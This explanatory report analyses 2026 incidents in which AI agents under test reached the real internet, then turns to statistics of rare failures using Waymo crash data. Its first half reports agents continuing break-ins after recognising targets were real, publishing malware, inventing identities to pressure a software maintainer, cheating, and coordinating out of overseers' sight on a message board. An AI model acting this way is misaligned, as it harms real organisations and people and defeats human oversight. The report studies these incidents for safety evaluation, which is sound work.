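After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation. Its instructions described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

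| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs, one organisation) | The target was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The target might be real, but was probably simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model | The target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. This incident matches a warning by Li and colleagues that a model might behave badly because it believed it was in a simulation.

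Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. This explanation fits the research model, which stopped once it recognised that its target was real, better than it fits Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the company was real, although in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also admits that going as far as Mythos 5 did was a fault in the model's behaviour, whatever it had concluded about the situation. The research model was the newest of the three, which might mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

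AISI had an incident of its own in late July. To measure the most the models could do, it had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two versions of a hacking task. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

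Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Of all the incidents, this one most resembles Anthropic's blackmail scenario, because the agent pressured an individual in order to achieve its goal, although the maintainer was not a scripted character.

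The test conditions may explain part of the behaviour. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Some agents also had faulty instructions that led them to believe the task had no legitimate solution, though others acted in the same way with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know when or to what extent the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

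### Incidents without a known total

Each incident shows that the behaviour can happen. AISI and Anthropic also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, which gives a rate for each. Agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of AISI's runs and broke into real organisations in about 1 in 23,500 of Anthropic's, so AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high.

Differences in the agents' character can't explain most of that gap, because Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents. AISI used one hard task and gave every agent an open connection. Anthropic's total covers all runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, probably including many in which it could reach the intended target and had no reason to look elsewhere. AISI also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

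AISI's 8% is an average across models with very different rates. Its figures imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. The other models did so in none of their 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI has said only that it launched tens of thousands of agents, so the last two rows of the table use assumed totals.

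| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| The 533 that were on the board well before the attack | over 90% |
| All that used the board (about 1,200) | about 58% |
| All that OpenAI launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |
| All that OpenAI launched, if there were 50,000 | 1.4% |

The first row is the best guide to what an agent does once its peers are organising an attack, and the last two rows give a closer estimate of the risk from launching one more agent. The 700 or so attackers should count as little more than one event when estimating how often such an attack will happen, because they shared a message board and followed one another's lead, and about 95% of them were copies of the same internal research model.

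Collections of incidents are even harder to turn into rates. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 21 come from recent Anthropic safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail, so it doesn't show that Claude misbehaves more than its rivals. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

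The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations that users had shared on the social network X from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 incidents related to scheming, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold. Writing for the site Sify, Bordoloi objects that the report relies more on its language than on its data.

Dividing the two totals gives 0.4%, but this is not the rate at which AI systems scheme, because people are much more likely to post a conversation in which an agent deleted their files than one in which it did what they asked. The increase is more informative because this bias was present at both the start and the end. Even so, the increase could be due to worse behaviour, more people using agents or more interest in posting such cases.

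### Between a laboratory and ordinary use

The 2026 break-ins are hard to classify as laboratory or field evidence. The forum post *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* defines "in the wild" as any setting that was not created to measure something. None of these incidents meets that definition, but the targets were real and no researcher had designed the opportunity to attack them.

The missing safeguards make the results especially hard to apply to ordinary users. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. If a model did this in 2% of runs without them, a hundredfold drop would leave 1 run in 5,000, so a company that ran a million such jobs would still have 200 cases. OpenAI measured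 the drop on hacking tasks, and it could be quite different for customers' everyday work. Anthropic states that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found.

For risks inside AI companies, however, the incidents are much closer to field evidence. Developers routinely test powerful models with safeguards off, so the incidents happened under ordinary working conditions for the people involved. AISI similarly warns that harm may come from agents in internal research as well as from criminals misusing public models.

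Some sceptics separate the model's conduct from the failures around it. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach distinguishes what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. He writes that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", referring to the number of agent actions that investigators recovered. He is right that a large number of actions is no evidence of a hostile purpose. But weak isolation explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why many of them continued after recognising that they had no permission.

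### Which predictions held up

The incidents confirm the general warning that agents pursuing a goal may knowingly break rules and deceive people without being told to. They show that this can happen outside contrived scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence against the view that it is very rare in ordinary use.

The warning about self-preservation has not come true in these cases. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. For what happened, OpenAI blames its agents' attempts to cheat, their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, their unauthorised communication and their habit of adopting one another's goals. The blackmail scenarios involved one agent at a time, so they could not have predicted the last two behaviours. AISI's more limited conclusion about attack ability has held up well, since Claude broke into weakly defended organisations.

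The incidents complicate METR's view that routine monitoring could catch such behaviour. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning during these tests. When it later ran them on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Running monitors on past records can't show whether staff would have acted on the alerts.

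METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved. They could then recreate the situation many times and count how often the agents attack. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

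## How much real-world use does it take to settle a claim about rare failures?

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. A clean record is therefore weak evidence against a rare failure unless the record is long, and a short calculation shows how long it must be.

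### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails in a share p of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The probability of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A thousand uses without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

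To rule out a failure rate of p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was lower. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

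*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This is a fair objection, but it hardly affects the 11 billion figure, because about 99 deaths would occur over that distance. It matters for much safer cars. For a car with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give 70 million miles, which can't be right because even a perfect car needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 435 million.

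If a chatbot fails in a particular way once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one such failure (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000). Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures a day.

Both calculations assume that the sample resembles later use. For example, a million conversations from a week when few people asked about elections are poor evidence about a failure that election questions trigger.

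### Injuries in Waymo's crashes

A driverless taxi service can cover more miles than any test programme could. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The totals in the first and last rows are calculated from its published percentages.

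| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

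Waymo builds its human baseline from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. A federal agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the human figure for injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

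The baseline counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human mileage total includes both cars, so both have to count as crashed. Counting the collision once would make people look about twice as safe as they are.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

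*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses a different baseline, the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas. The researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than the human baseline (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

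The two human baselines differ greatly, as the table of injury crashes per million miles shows.

| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | People, Waymo's baseline | People, IIHS's baseline | Reduction on each baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% or 47% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% or 58% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% or 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% or 63% |

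The lower reduction in each row comes from a comparison that is unfair to Waymo. The comparison includes every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only police-recorded injuries in human drivers' crashes, uses data from different years, and doesn't adjust for which parts of the city the taxis use. Even so, Waymo's rate is about half the human rate or lower in all four cities, so it is well established that its cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver there. The size of the difference depends a good deal on the baseline, especially in San Francisco.

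### Deaths are a harder case

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. If that baseline is exact, the result is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. The serious-crash category includes deaths, but Waymo doesn't report them separately because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable comparison.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths and uses a national rate for all roads. The IIHS data are a better match, with 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars had been in one, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a fleet no safer than people would do that well less than 2%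 of the time. With two, the figure would be 6%. One more fatal crash could therefore change the conclusion, even if a speeding driver caused it by hitting a stationary taxi.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. But human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet just as dangerous would have none a third of the time.

The reduction in deaths may differ from the reduction in injuries. Waymo's reductions range from 48% to 97% across crash types, so the effect on deaths depends on which types kill people. Waymo points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't show how many fewer.

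### Objections to the record

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. Federal rules require the company to report crashes, but it reports its mileage voluntarily, and Teoh and colleagues had to rely on those figures. If there were no real reduction, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to produce the 68% reduction they found. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than with human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the result.

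*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the ratio is 1. A language model classified the crashes by type with 74% accuracy, but its errors made the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it was. These results fit Waymo's own figures, though the mix of crash types can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

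Robotaxis also often drive with no one inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a strong reply, because having no one on board doesn't make such a crash less likely.

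According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Adjusting the baseline makes the comparison fair within those cities, but doesn't show how the cars would perform in other conditions, such as a blizzard in Minneapolis.

Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and the figure is still 82% a hundred million miles later. The reduction over the most recent hundred million must have been about the same, if the methods and the mix of cities didn't change much. This is evidence against a gradual decline in safety, but it doesn't show whether last week's update is safe. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have two or three injury crashes a week, so a doubling would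 probably become clear within a month or so. They have a serious injury crash about every five months, so a doubling in serious crashes could go unnoticed for a year.

Remote staff sometimes give Waymo's cars information in confusing situations. Waymo says an outside audit found that this help follows industry best practice. The crash record therefore covers the cars and staff together. This doesn't matter to a passenger choosing a taxi, but it does matter to anyone arguing that AI can drive without people, because the record might be worse if Waymo cut the staff.

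The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries. That is the relevant comparison for a city, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

### Records made for regulators

No similar comparison exists for Waymo's rivals, because they publish little or no mileage. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why the records these companies file with regulators can't fill the gap. California, for example, has required companies to report disengagements, which are moments during a test when the automation stops driving and a person may take over. A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its staff to take over early, will report more disengagements than a reckless company that tests on empty roads. The state says the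 reports aren't meant for comparing companies.

Federal crash reports exist mainly to help regulators find defects. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records, which described 977 incidents, and only 159 of those were crashes on public roads that a person might have reported. Counting the raw records would have overstated the number of such crashes tenfold. In June 2025, regulators raised the damage threshold for reporting, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean safer driving.

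A tow is an unreliable sign that an automated car was in a serious crash, because operators collect a car that can't resume driving itself even if it is barely scratched. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When he treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, serious reversing accidents seemed ten times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. When he included only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing accidents counted as serious.

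Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators state the claim first and then specify the outcome, the mileage or other exposure, the conditions and the comparison it requires. They present no new crash rates, and their proposal doesn't solve the main problem, that the company with the best data also has the most to gain from the result. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage reports for each location.

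### Learning from fewer miles

Evaluators can count milder events, which happen more often. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a car needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it injures people less often than human drivers do. Near misses, such as emergency braking, are more common still. Using milder events to compare the risk of severe ones assumes that they lead to severe ones equally often for both kinds of driver. Suppose a robotaxi has half as many near misses as a person, but one in 500 of them ends in a crash, compared with one in 2,000 for the person. The robotaxi would crash twice as often, even though counting near misses would make it look twice as safe.

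Another approach is to test risky situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Each failure gets a weight equal to the situation's share of real use divided by its share of the test:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) ÷ (number of tests)

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about a child's medicine dose, and a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one in 1,000 of those and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is one in 10 million. Testers run 10,000 conversations about doses and 10,000 ordinary ones, and see ten failures. They weight each failure by the share of dose conversations in real use divided by their share in the test, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 10 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, or one in 10 million, which is correct. A random sample would need about 100 million conversations to produce ten failures.

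If questions about doses are three times as common as the testers think, their estimate will be a third of the true rate. The testers must also know which kinds of question cause failures. The 10,000 ordinary conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate in such conversations is below 3 in 10,000, a limit 3,000 times the rate they estimated. Oversampling therefore saves a great deal of testing, but almost only for dangers the testers already know about.

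Simulation can supply test miles without driving on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 test runs of the driving software Autoware Universe in simulated traffic. The software crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. It received perfect information about its surroundings, so the test covered only its decisions. The result could mean that the software drives very badly or that the simulated traffic is too harsh. Comparing the simulated crash rate with the software's crash rate on real roads would help tell which.

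Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the view that Waymo would prevent many deaths, but the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it leaves out any that the software would cause and people would avoid.

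There is reason to trust a simulator when its predictions match later events, and OpenAI tested its deployment simulation this way. A taxi company could check predicted injury crashes against its own record within months, but checking predicted deaths would still take hundreds of millions of miles.
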